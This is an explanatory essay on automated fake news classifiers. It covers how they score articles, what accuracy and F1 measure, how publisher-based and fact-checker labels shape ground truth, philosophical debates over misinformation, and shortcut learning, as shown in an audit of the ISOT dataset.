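# Explainability and truth in automated fake news classification

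## How a fake news classifier works

Automated fake news classification uses computer programs to sort news items into two classes, usually named "real" and "fake". Most rely on machine learning. A developer supplies thousands of labeled articles, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. These programs are meant to help social media platforms screen out misleading stories quickly and help fact-checkers, whose work is slow and expensive, get more done.

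Published scores for fake news classifiers are often very high. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026), an academic publisher's press release, describes a program by Y. D. Jonnala and J. S. Devi that was more than 98% accurate in tests on two datasets. The program works on text alone, and its developers have not yet tried it on live social media. They next plan to find out whether it can tell legitimate reporting from deceptive material that closely resembles it. Because of how developers build and test such programs, the 98% score does not answer that question.

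### From articles to a score

The developer first collects articles and labels each one, say 1 for fake and 0 for real. The labels come from fact-checkers in some datasets and from the publisher's reputation in others. Training and testing both treat these labels as correct, so they are called the ground truth. The developer also chooses the classes. Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, in *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models*, use three: real news, fake news by humans and fake news by language models.

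Jonnala and Devi next cleaned the text by removing web addresses, punctuation and "stop words", which are very common words such as "the" and "of". This is routine, but it can remove a good deal of meaning. Many standard stop-word lists include "not", and removing it turns "the vaccine did not cause the deaths" into the same input as "the vaccine did cause the deaths". Removing punctuation also deletes the quotation marks that separate an outlet's own claims from those it quotes.

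The program then converts the article into numbers. The simplest method counts how often each word occurs in the article. A common refinement multiplies each count by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of articles in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word, so that words that appear in nearly every article count for little.

Now the developer fits a model, a formula that turns those numbers into a verdict. Logistic regression is the standard simple case. Every word has a weight, positive if it points towards "fake" and negative if it points towards "real". The program multiplies each word's number by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

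$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the word counts, $w_1$ to $w_n$ the weights, $b$ the constant, and $p$ the estimated probability that the article belongs to the class "fake". If $p$ is above 0.5, the program usually flags the article.

Suppose a classifier uses only two words, and training has produced a constant of −0.4, a weight of 1.1 for "shocking" and a weight of −0.8 for "spokesman". An article with "shocking" twice and "spokesman" once gets $z = -0.4 + 2.2 - 0.8 = 1.0$, so $p$ is about 0.73 and the program flags it. If an editor deletes one "shocking" without changing any factual claim, $z$ drops to −0.1 and $p$ to about 0.48, and the program classifies the article as real.

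Training finds the weights by making the following quantity as small as possible over all the training articles:

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of article $i$ and $p_i$ is the program's output for it. Outputs close to the labels keep $L$ small, and a confident mistake adds a lot to it. Nothing in the formula refers to what happened in the world. Veracity (whether what an article says is true) affects the weights only so far as it affects the labels.

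Jonnala and Devi used a transformer, a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. It can distinguish "the minister sued the newspaper" from "the newspaper sued the minister", whereas a logistic regression on word counts must give both the same score because their counts are identical. The transformer first assigns each word, or piece of a word, a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes its position. Each layer then updates every vector by mixing in the vectors of other words, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors themselves. The vector for "sued" comes to carry information about who sued whom. After the last layer, the network condenses the article into one vector, and a final step much like the logistic regression above turns that vector into a probability.

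A transformer has far richer features to work with, but when developers train it on labelled news, it still learns to predict the label. However, most transformers have already been trained on huge bodies of general text, which can leave a good deal of factual information in the network. Training on news labels uses that information only where it helps predict the labels. Developers can also skip the training on news labels. Some of the eight models that Sabri and colleagues compared are large language models that received only a prompt with a few examples.

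Someone has to choose the settings that stay fixed during training, such as how large a correction the procedure makes after each error. Jonnala and Devi used a "deer-hunting optimisation algorithm" to choose them, a search method based on the way human hunters track prey. The method only looks for settings that make the model perform better and adds no new information about the news.

Finally, the developer tests the program on held-out articles, which were not used in training. Choosing the program's settings requires another separate set of articles, because tuning them on the test articles would inflate the score. Testing on held-out articles can reveal that a program has merely memorised its training examples. A high score can still be misleading if the program relies on a quirk found throughout the collection, because the training and test articles share that quirk.

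### What the scores measure

Inderscience described an accuracy above 98% as missing only one or two fake items in every 100, but accuracy also counts the real articles classified correctly. The table gives invented counts for a test on 1,000 articles, 100 of them fake.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake articles | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Real articles | 5 | 895 | 900 |

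Suppose a program classifies 1,000 articles, 100 of them fake. It flags 85 of the fake articles and passes 895 of the 900 real ones. Its accuracy, the share of all articles it classifies correctly, is (85 + 895) / 1,000, or 98%. Its recall, the share of fake articles it flags, is 85%. A program that passed every article as real would still have an accuracy of 90%, but its recall would be zero.

The "flagged" column includes five false positives, which are real articles that the program flags as fake. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, 85 out of 90, or about 94%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is about 0.89 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't get a high F1 score by doing well on only one of them. Flagging all 1,000 articles would give a recall of 100% and a precision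 of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while the F1 score is 18%.

Precision also depends on how common fake articles are. If the same program, with the same error rates, runs on 10,000 articles, of which 100 are fake, it flags 85 of the fake ones and about 55 of the 9,900 real ones. Its precision falls from 94% to about 61%.

This is why it helps when developers publish all four measures. *A Robust Hybrid Ensemble Model with Deep Feature Engineering Techniques* reports them for a system that combines several models by weighted vote. On FA-KES, a collection of articles about the war in Syria, the system had 100% recall and 97.7% precision, with accuracy and F1 both just under 99%. If "fake" is the class counted, the system caught every fake article, and about two in every 100 articles it flagged were real. On LIAR, a collection of short political statements, all four measures were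 between 98% and 99%.

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare. *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News* (Gautam, November 2026) describes a system with 79% accuracy on the 72,095 items of the WELFake dataset. It might be a worse program than the ones that score 98%, or its test might have been harder, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

### Three kinds of input

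The classifiers described so far are content-only, meaning they label an article from its text alone. Other detectors use other inputs, and the choice of inputs matters more for explainability and truth than the choice of model. Suppose a story reports that a city council has voted to close its main library.

A content-only classifier processes only the wording of the story. A social-context detector uses data on how fast the story spreads and on the accounts that share it, including their age, their links to each other and their other posts. Inderscience mentions that Jonnala and Devi's system could be extended to include relationships between content and the users who post it. An evidence-based detector searches for documents about the vote, such as the council's minutes or local coverage, and classifies them as supporting or refuting the claim.

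Developers can combine these inputs in one system, but only the evidence-based detector searches for information about the vote. The other two rely on an indirect link: false stories tend to have a certain style or spread in a certain way. These correlations may be strong, but they can hold in one collection of news and fail in another.

### What "fake" refers to

The word "fake" can mean at least four things: the story is false, its author intends to deceive, it imitates the form of news, or it comes from an unreliable source. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. An honest mistake in a careful newspaper is false but has none of the other three properties. Satire can be false and imitate news without any intent to deceive. An unreliable site can publish a true story, such as a correct football result.

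Detecting falsehood requires facts about the world, detecting intent requires knowledge of the author's state of mind, and judging reliability requires knowledge of the source's track record. Of the four, only imitation of news is largely visible on the page.

Common definitions combine these properties in different ways. Collins Dictionary, which made "fake news" its word of the year for 2017, defines it as "false, often sensational, information disseminated under the guise of news reporting" (quoted in Martin (2019), *VB2018 paper*). This definition includes falsehood and imitation but doesn't specify intent. Kathigi, Nair and colleagues, who build detectors, add a purpose by defining fake news as false material in the guise of real news that tries to manipulate people's opinions. The British parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee puts the most emphasis on purpose in *Disinformation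 and ‘fake news’*. It applied the word "disinformation" to Russian support for organisations that spread false content and hyper-partisan content, which need not be false, in order to undermine public confidence and destabilise democratic states.

*Fake News!* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) reviews philosophers' attempts to distinguish misinformation, disinformation and fake news more sharply. Misinformation usually means misleading content that people produce or share without meaning to mislead, while disinformation means misleading content that they spread in order to mislead. Some writers use "misinformation" for both. Several philosophers, including Jaster and Lanius, and Pritchard, treat "fake news" as roughly synonymous with disinformation in this sense.

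The disputes are mainly about what disinformation requires. Floridi, in his later account, and Fetzer treat it as similar to lying, in that the source believes the content is false and spreads it to mislead. Fallis objects that true statements can also mislead. For example, *The Lancet* did publish an article linking vaccines to autism, but saying so without mentioning that the journal retracted it in 2010 is seriously misleading. Writers who want a separate word for true content of this kind call it malinformation. Fallis defines disinformation as misleading content whose function is to mislead. This definition does not require intent either, since a function can evolve without anybody designing it. Harris argues that disinformation may aim to make true beliefs harder to form, without promoting any particular false belief. Simion argues that disinformation essentially generates ignorance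 and need not be false or misleading.

Habgood-Coote would drop the phrase "fake news" and describe each failure in its own terms. Weatherall and O'Connor disagree because they think the phrase has a clear core meaning dating from 2016, namely websites that imitated the names, addresses and page designs of small independent news outlets. They are more sceptical of a sharp line between misinformation and disinformation. If one person claims that sunspots are the main driver of climate change while knowing this is untrue, and another believes the claim and passes it on, the same content is disinformation from the first person and misinformation from the second.

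A content-only classifier gives the same output whenever it receives the same text. If two people post identical words and only one of them is spreading disinformation, the classifier cannot get both cases right, however well it was trained. A developer who promises to detect disinformation from text alone must therefore mean something weaker, perhaps that some ways of writing are more common among people who intend to deceive.

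### Explaining an output and justifying a verdict

Suppose that the library story is the article that scored 0.73 in the example above, and that its publisher asks why the program flagged it. A correct answer is that "shocking" (weight 1.1) appears twice, "spokesman" (weight −0.8) appears once, and the total exceeds the threshold. This fully explains the output, but it gives no reason to believe that the council did not vote to close the library. Minutes showing that the council voted to keep it open would give such a reason, even if the program had passed the story as real.

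A defender of the program could reply that people routinely rely on instruments they do not understand. If nine in ten flagged articles have turned out to be false, a flag is some evidence that the next flagged article is false, however the program works. This seems right, and it is probably the best argument for using a content-only classifier. But it assumes that the nine in ten were actually false, not just labeled "fake", and that the next article resembles the ones in the test. The evidence also applies to flagged articles as a group. It does not identify a false claim in the library story, so a publisher contesting the flag has no specific claim to defend.

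## What the labels "real" and "fake" measure

Some datasets label every article with its publisher's rating, and others use fact-checkers' verdicts on individual claims. Publisher ratings make it easy to label millions of articles, but they measure the source's reputation. Fact-checkers' verdicts come closer to measuring truth, but they are scarce, and developers have to simplify them before a classifier can use them.

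### Labelling the publisher

ISOT, a collection that many developers use to test classifiers, labels each article by its publisher, so nobody needed to check the articles themselves. According to Cultural Cartography's *corpus isot fake news*, the 21,416 "real" articles all come from the news agency Reuters. The 22,828 "fake" ones come from websites that the compilers judged unreliable with the help of Wikipedia and PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation.

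Rating websites instead of individual articles can save a great deal of labour. *A consolidated and cleaned up version of the "opensources.co Fake News dataset"* repackages the Fake News Corpus, which sorts 8,529,090 articles into 12 classes using ratings of 647 websites. Each rating labels about 13,000 articles on average.

Suppose a website with a long record of inventing miracle cures correctly reports that the central bank has raised interest rates by a quarter of a point. A dataset that labels stories by publisher would mark this one as fake. If the site copied the story word for word from Reuters, the dataset could contain the same text twice, labelled once as real and once as fake. A content-only classifier gives both copies the same probability $p$. Their combined training loss, $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so training pushes the output towards 0.5 even though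 the story is true.

Publisher labels also distort test scores. Suppose a test set contains 100 articles from poor outlets, 60 of them false, and 100 from good outlets, 2 of them false. A program that recognised every false article would flag 62. Under publisher labels, the 40 true articles from poor outlets would count as misses and the 2 false ones from good outlets as false positives, so the program would score 158 out of 200, or 79%, while a program that recognised only the publishers would score 100%.

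*Unsupervised Domain-agnostic Fake News Detection using Multi-modal Weak Signals* (2023) raises two further practical problems. Some outlets publish both real and fake news, so no single label suits them, and new or little-known outlets are missing from the databases.

Publisher labels still carry some information about truth. *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) compared them with labels based on individual claims. The researchers gathered 400 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes and the news organisations AP and NPR, then found 256 matching tweet cascades (each a tweet and its retweets) and labelled them by hand. The two kinds of label correlated well overall, but part of the agreement may come from the design, since the researchers treated AP and NPR stories as reliable because of who published them.

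For some purposes, source credibility is also the right thing to measure. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels tweets by the sites they link to and describes the result as a measure of source credibility. It points out that when X first recommends a tweet, nobody has yet reached a verdict on its claim. The method labeled only about 2.2% of the records in the corpus, because a tweet that links to no listed site gets no label.

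### Labelling the claim

LIAR contains about 12,800 short statements from political speeches and social media, with the grades that PolitiFact's journalists gave them. The six grades are "true", "mostly true", "half true", "barely true" (which PolitiFact now calls "mostly false"), "false" and "pants on fire", which is for claims that are ridiculous as well as false. To train a classifier with two classes, a developer has to divide this scale in two, and where they divide it determines whether a half-true statement counts as real or fake.

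Fact-checkers work slowly, so developers apply their verdicts to additional material. University of New Brunswick's *truthseeker 2023* describes a dataset of more than 180,000 tweets that started from 700 real and 700 fake PolitiFact items. The team searched Twitter for keywords related to each item and found over 130 tweets per verdict on average. A tweet about a false claim may repeat it, mock it or debunk it, so developers cannot simply give the tweet the same verdict as the claim.

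*Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) examines a claim-labelling project called CLARITI. Over about eight months, two social scientists met regularly with two data scientists who were building the project's misinformation classifier, and all four wrote up the results together. They looked for "contingencies", points in the work where a different decision could have led to a different outcome.

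The data scientists collected roughly 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations and more than 20 million related tweets in 41 languages. They chose their sources partly because the data were easy to get, and partly because other researchers used the same ones, which would simplify comparisons.

Fact-checkers word their verdicts in many ways, so the team trained a model to sort them into "factual", "misinformation" and "other". "Half true" went into "misinformation". The team dropped the "other" class, which held inconclusive verdicts such as "not sure", and kept only claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous. Each decision seems defensible, but together they remove many of the claims that are hard to judge, so a high score on this dataset would be weak evidence of how the classifier handles disputed claims.

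About 95% of the remaining claims were misinformation, since fact-checkers spend much of their time debunking. When the classes are this uneven, accuracy and the F1 score for misinformation alone are both misleading. A program that labelled every claim as misinformation would have an F1 score of about 0.97 for that class. The team therefore reported F1 scores for both classes.

The team could have remedied this by adding articles from trusted outlets to the factual class. They decided against it because those articles would have differed from the fact-checked claims in other ways, and the classifier could have learned those differences. The ISOT dataset has this problem because all its real articles come from one agency, and researchers have audited it for such differences.

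CLARITI is a single project, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues don't present it as typical. They cite a 2018 comparison by Lim of two major American fact-checking organisations, which rarely checked the same statements and, when they did, agreed little on ambiguous grades such as "mostly true" and "mostly false". The four researchers still consider fact-checking useful against misinformation, but they object that technical papers rarely explain why a particular source of labels deserves trust.

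### How the choice of ground truth changes verdicts

Dorit Nevo, Benjamin Horne and Susan Smith studied the mistakes fake news detectors make, using about 140,000 news articles from one month of 2021. They concluded that it matters who chooses the ground truth, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Automated Fake News Detection* (2024). One model may flag content that another passes, and developers may disagree about which model is best. The people who supply the labels may be unsure whether an item is real. A model can also treat a source as reliable when the source's accuracy varies by topic.

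NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100, awards 12.5 points for handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly and 7.5 for clearly labelling advertising. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021), a study on predicting whether a news source is reliable, used these scores to label sources above 90 "reliable" and those below 40 "unreliable". It also labelled sources "unreliable" if the Open Sources list marked them as unreliable, fake or conspiracy sites.

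Under this rule, a site that lost only the 12.5 points for mixing news with opinion would score 87.5 and drop out of the reliable class, even if every fact it printed was correct. With a threshold of 80, all its articles would count as reliable. The rule also leaves out most sites that score between 40 and 90, which are probably the hardest to classify.

Cost also affects the choice of rater. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021), a large news dataset, takes all its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the factuality of news outlets, and records them on a scale from 0 to 5. The compilers considered these the most complete and up-to-date ratings openly available, whereas NewsGuard's were not free. They encouraged researchers to check the ratings against other services where they could.

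Using a different rater may affect the labels less than using a different threshold. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* cites work by Lin and colleagues showing that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings agree closely with those of other experts and of crowds. But agreement that a site is generally poor doesn't establish whether its report on interest rates is true.

Nevo and her colleagues blame part of the problem on researchers who rank models by performance and publish work only on the best one, without considering where people will use it. Xiao and Mayer's *SoK* surveyed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection and found common errors in the design of datasets and methods across several disciplines. The tasks in these papers often differed meaningfully from the ones that online services face.

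### Construct legitimacy and construct validity

In *Machine learning, misinformation, and citizen science*, the philosopher of science Yee (2023) separates two kinds of complaint about labels. He borrows his terms from psychometrics, which measures things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. A "construct" is the concept that a measurement is supposed to capture. The first kind of complaint is about construct legitimacy, which is whether a background theory of misinformation justifies the concept. The second is about construct validity, which is whether the classifier adequately tracks the concept.

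Suppose a developer defines "misinformation" as false statements and then labels articles by publisher. A critic who thinks true but misleading statements should also count is disputing the legitimacy of the construct. A critic who accepts the definition but thinks publisher ratings are a poor test of falsehood is disputing validity. A score of 98% doesn't settle either dispute, because it measures how well the classifier's outputs match the labels, and both critics object to the labels.

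Yee also adds to the usual definition of construct validity the requirement that a classifier's outputs fit the "informational preferences and goals" of the people with a stake in it. Validity then depends partly on what people want from information, and much of the disagreement about his view is over whether that is right.

He describes the path from human judgement to classifier output in seven stages:

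- **A.** Journalists, researchers, officials and ordinary readers form their own views about which items are misinformation.
- **B.** Developers accept a small, usually unrepresentative part of these judgements as legitimate. The concept behind them becomes the construct.
- **C.** The people training the classifier label a dataset in line with the construct.
- **D.** A training procedure fits the classifier.
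- **E.** Developers run it on new data and compute scores such as precision.
- **F.** People use the outputs to draw conclusions about the new data, and perhaps to make policy.
- **G.** If they are happy with the results, the process ends. Otherwise they revise the labels, which takes them back to C, or the concept itself, which takes them back to B.

Yee argues that almost all the research deals with stages D to F. His examples of who did the labelling show how much can happen before those stages. Shao and colleagues studied tweets from around the 2016 American election and took their list of low-credibility sources from journalists and other researchers. Castillo and colleagues studied rumours after the 2010 Chilean earthquake and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how credible each topic was.

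Coan and colleagues built a classifier for climate change denial using labels from 30 volunteers from the team behind the website SkepticalScience. Jin and colleagues trained a detector of fake images on labels from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo and from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The detector's score therefore partly measures its agreement with the judgements of a government body.

Yee objects that nobody has settled what qualifies a person or group to label misinformation. Who should have that authority is partly a political question, but there is also a technical problem, because researchers who use the same word are training classifiers on different concepts. Shu and Liu require an article to be intentionally and verifiably false. Swire-Thompson and Lazer define health misinformation as information contrary to the scientific consensus, so a correct claim can be misinformation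 until the consensus changes. Coan and colleagues define climate misinformation as claims that contain reasoning fallacies, but a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion.

Ordinary usage of "misinformation" is different again. Yee cites a survey by Osman and colleagues of 4,407 people in Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States. As many as 69% considered misinformation to be information designed to mislead. About 49% said it typically exaggerates conclusions from facts, and a similar share said it leaves out information. A classifier that detected falsehood perfectly would still miss much of what these people mean by misinformation.

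### When standards change

A classifier learns the labels that annotators gave at a particular time. Yee (2025) argues in *The limits of machine learning models of misinformation* that this is a serious weakness because communities change their standards of information. In his view, people judge a message to be misinformation when they think it violates their community's conventions for that kind of information, which are usually about what is true or misleading. Old labels are a good guide only while these conventions are fairly stable, and he thinks they often don't stay stable for long.

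Distribution shift can affect either the articles, $x$, or their labels, $y$. When a pandemic begins and articles about masks appear, the mix of articles, $P(x)$, changes. When people come to judge the same article differently, the probability of a label given the article, $P(y \mid x)$, changes. More articles with the old labels can't correct for this second kind of shift.

Labels changed for the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. Early in 2021, calls to take it seriously grew, and fact-checkers quickly changed their position. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount that, during the controversy, Facebook's automated system labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation. Facebook corrected the label after the outlet complained. A classifier trained on labels from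 2020 could keep flagging the laboratory theory long after fact-checkers had stopped.

Yee distinguishes five kinds of distribution shift in the 2025 paper. In his earlier paper, he had already described several ways a classifier's data can change. Platforms revise their policies suddenly, as Facebook did when it started removing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Users change what they share as their beliefs change. Whole populations can also revise their idea of misinformation, and Yee gives the example of Russians who learned the scale of Stalin's propaganda from the Smolensk Archive, which the historian Merle Fainsod first made public in 1958.

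Differences between countries can cause similar problems. Horne and colleagues trained classifiers on American and British news and found that the classifiers performed poorly on unreliable sources outside the training data. The researchers attributed this partly to how widely those sources vary in writing style. Combining the American and British data did not help.

Yee considers three remedies. He rejects larger static training sets as inadequate, since a bigger sample of old judgements only gives a more precise estimate of the old standard. He rejects social engineering as unethical. Here the term presumably means managing people's standards so that the classifier continues to fit them. He prefers dynamic sampling, in which developers keep collecting new data as judgements change.

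Dynamic sampling needs a steady supply of new labels, which may be hard to get. *Yesterday's News* (2024), which introduces a benchmark for testing classifiers on unfamiliar news, observes that misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label it at scale. Publisher ratings would be quicker to apply, but they bring back the problem of mislabeling true stories from poor outlets. Yee adds that values are hard to express in code, especially when they keep changing.

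Yee concludes that misinformation classifiers are at most a kind of recommender system and are not literally truth detectors. A film recommender predicts which films a user will like, and its success doesn't depend on whether the films are any good. In Yee's view, a misinformation classifier similarly predicts which items a community would reject.

### Claims that are plainly true or false

Many news claims are true or false regardless of what a community prefers. For example, the central bank either raised interest rates on Thursday or it didn't. If competent fact-checkers label such claims, their labels will nearly always match the facts, so a program that could predict the labels would also be predicting the truth. Calling the program a recommender system would then be misleading, even though it learned from human judgements.

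In the 2023 paper, Yee argues that falsehood can't be what defines misinformation, because many once-successful scientific theories have turned out to be false and it would be absurd to call most of science misinformation. This may well show that some falsehoods aren't misinformation, but it does little to show that whether an invented interest rate rise counts as misinformation depends on anybody's preferences. Classical mechanics is false in the quantum realm but still gives excellent predictions for bridges, while the invented rate rise has no comparable merit.

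Yee's argument is stronger for photographs, which aren't propositions and so can't be literally true or false. An altered photograph may be misleading if its audience takes it as news but harmless if they take it as a joke. He is also right that people can accept the evidence for human-caused climate change and still disagree about whether activists overstate its severity.

Yee's vaccine example is weaker. He suggests that someone who gives great weight to rare but severe side effects might consistently call COVID-19 vaccines "ineffective". Those side effects could be a reason to refuse a vaccine, but effectiveness ordinarily means how well a vaccine prevents disease. A fact-checker could therefore assess the claim without taking a side on how much risk is acceptable.

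Yee tests his own view on an imaginary, isolated community whose members all believe in astrology. They train a classifier to flag posts that contradict astrological findings, and it scores very well. By Yee's criteria the classifier is construct valid, and he accepts this result even though it might flag a correct warning from astronomers about an approaching asteroid. He reasons that the astrologers are following the best standards they have and aren't misleading one another. If the classifier also affected people outside the community who didn't believe in astrology, he would no longer call it valid.

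However, the asteroid would still arrive, and a community member deciding whether to take shelter needs to know if the warning is true. A classifier that is valid in Yee's sense can't help with that. It seems better to treat veracity and a community's standards as separate constructs. A developer can try to measure either one, but labels that fit the astrologers' standards perfectly may be useless for measuring veracity.

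Yee's point about time holds despite this objection. Fact-checkers changed their verdicts on the laboratory theory of COVID-19's origin between 2020 and 2021, although the origin itself had not changed. Even a developer who cares only about truth has to replace labels when the evidence changes and leave some claims unlabelled while the evidence is inconclusive.

Appealing to plain facts also helps only when someone has checked the claim. A Reuters report of a rate rise would be labeled real in the ISOT dataset because Reuters published it. The same report from a site on the compilers' unreliable list would be labeled fake, and no one would have checked the interest rate in either case.

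## What classifiers learn from news datasets

If every "real" article in a dataset comes from Reuters, a classifier can score well by recognising Reuters articles, even with no information about the events they report. Researchers call this shortcut learning because the classifier relies on a pattern that predicts the labels but has no bearing on whether the content is true. Labels that track the source make shortcuts possible, but only experiments can establish how far classifiers depend on them.

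### Publisher signature and content

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits the ISOT collection and treats each article as a pair $(s, c)$. The publisher signature $s$ is the publisher's style, formatting and editorial habits, and the content $c$ is the part that bears on whether the article is true.

Suppose a collection contains 500 true articles in the style of a news agency and 500 false ones in the style of a gossip site. The rules "flag gossip style" and "flag false claims" both classify all 1,000 articles correctly, so the data don't favour either rule. The rules differ only on articles that the collection lacks, which are false ones in agency style and true ones in gossip style, and the style rule misclassifies all of them.

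Verma expresses the problem with mutual information, which measures how much knowing $s$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$:

$$I(s;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid s)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(y \mid s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $s$ is known. In the invented collection, $H(y)$ is 1 bit and knowing the style removes all of it, so $I(s;y) = 1$. If half the articles in each style are false when the program is in use, knowing the style removes none of the uncertainty, so $I(s;y) = 0$. A benchmark encourages shortcut learning when $I(s;y)$ is much larger in the benchmark than in use.

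A stricter definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with choosing the best algorithm for a given problem. In the notation used here, $s$ is a spurious feature if

$$s \not\perp y \mid c \ \text{ in training}, \qquad s \perp y \mid c \ \text{ in use}$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In training, $s$ carries information about the label that $c$ lacks. The invented collection doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who knew $c$ could already predict every label. ISOT does meet it, because an accurate report of a rate rise counts as fake if it comes from a listed site. Knowing the content leaves some doubt about the label, and knowing the publisher removes it.

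With publisher labels, then, $s$ is the better predictor, and even an ideal learner would use it. When fact-checkers label individual claims, truth should predict the labels better than style does, but a classifier may still rely on style. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that neural networks don't always rely on the better predictor. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the labels, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it.

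To separate the two, they generated artificial datasets with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it less often, 85% of the time in some experiments. They made the shortcut's signal in the input up to 64 times stronger, then compared each trained network with a statistically optimal classifier. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and could prefer it to the core feature if its signal was strong enough. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while linear models were relatively unbiased. An image classifier similarly favoured a large object over a smaller one that predicted the label more reliably.

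None of these experiments used news, and researchers have no agreed way to measure availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that it is hard to define mathematically and lists several competing proposals. For news, though, it seems fairly clear that house style is easier to extract than truth. A network can pick up a house style from the text, but a report of an invented rate rise may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a report of a real one.

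### The ISOT audit

Verma used simple linear classifiers, whose word weights he could inspect, and varied the data they received. His copy of the ISOT dataset, from Kaggle, has 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. He found three leaks, or information that reveals the label or the test answers.

- **Subject.** Each article comes with a subject field. The real articles have only the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others. A classifier that received this field and none of the article's text had an F1 score of 1.000.
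- **Agency name.** The name Reuters appears in 99.2% of the real articles, usually in the opening dateline, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. It follows that a program that only searched for the name would classify about 99.6% of the collection correctly, which is in the range of published results.
- **Duplicates.** The collection contains 6,251 duplicate articles. If a developer splits it at random without removing them, 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set.

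Removing the leaks made surprisingly little difference. A logistic regression given titles and article text had an F1 score of 0.9935. After Verma removed the agency name and the duplicates, and with the subject field excluded, it still scored 0.9814. The leaks are real errors, but they can't be the main reason ISOT is easy to classify.

He then looked for the remaining signal. Training on only 543 articles, 2% of the usual number, gave an F1 score of 0.933. Titles alone gave 0.927. He also ranked single words by the size of their weights and deleted the strongest from the vocabulary. The score was 0.976 without the top ten words, 0.960 without the top hundred and 0.926 without the top thousand.

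The deleted words show what the classifier had been using. They include "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from web pages that embed videos and credit their pictures to Getty Images. Such words reflect how a newsroom works and which publishing software it uses. Thousands of such small habits separate the articles in the same way, so a developer can't clean the collection by deleting a list of words.

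Some of the strongest predictors are political words, such as "gop", "obama" and "hillary". These words are part of an article's content, so the classifier does not rely on style alone. However, mentioning Obama does not make a report more or less accurate. The words separate the two groups of publishers by what they write about, which is another shortcut.

### Changing the topic, the date and the dataset

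If a classifier relies on topic and style, it should do worse when these change. Verma tested this with another linear classifier, the passive-aggressive classifier, which had scored 0.9905 on a random split. This time he trained it on Reuters reports about politics and fake articles from three of the six subjects, then tested it on Reuters world news and fake articles from the other three. Its F1 score fell to 0.807 and its precision from 0.993 to 0.701.

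Verma warns against treating the 18-point drop in F1 as an equal loss in the ability to tell fake articles from real ones. Fake articles made up 46% of the ordinary test but only 12% of the new one, and F1 depends on that share. When he resampled the real articles to restore the original share, F1 was 0.943. With the new share and the best possible threshold, it was 0.889. He attributes most of the drop to the change in share and to miscalibration, meaning that the classifier's scores no longer suited its threshold.

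Verma also measured how well the classifier ranked articles. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. This measure tends to fall as fake articles become rarer, though he treats it as unaffected by their share. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake article scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, does not have this problem. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.987, so the classifier still ranked articles well.

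The classifier's F1 fell sharply on new topics because its false positive rate rose. On the ordinary test, it flagged 24 of 4,186 real articles as fake, or about 0.6%. Verma's figures imply that it flagged about 5.5% of the real articles on new topics. Real articles outnumbered fake ones there by more than seven to one, so 30% of the flagged articles were real. The rarity of fake articles does not explain the drop by itself, since F1 was still 0.977 on a separate test of later articles, only 11% of which were fake. A better threshold would help, but finding one requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a developer may not have.

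The topic test was also fairly lenient because every real article in both halves came from Reuters, so the classifier could keep using the agency's house style when the subject changed. This probably helps explain why the ranking held up so well.

Testing on later articles barely affected the ranking, with an AUC of 0.999. Developers often recommend splitting by date because it resembles real use. But house styles may change little over a year or two, so a classifier that depends on them can still pass such a test.

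Verma repeated these tests with DistilBERT, a transformer with about 66 million parameters, to see whether a model that can represent meaning better would use the content instead. DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the ordinary test but much worse on new topics.

| Test | Linear classifier, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Later articles | 0.977 | 0.992 |
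| New topics | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New topics, original share of fake articles | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| New topics, best possible threshold | 0.889 | 0.802 |

Going by the published figures, DistilBERT flagged nearly all the fake articles on new topics as fake, but also about 77% of the real ones. Five runs with different random seeds gave similar results. The developer would have had no warning, because the model's F1 score was 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the same topics as the training set.

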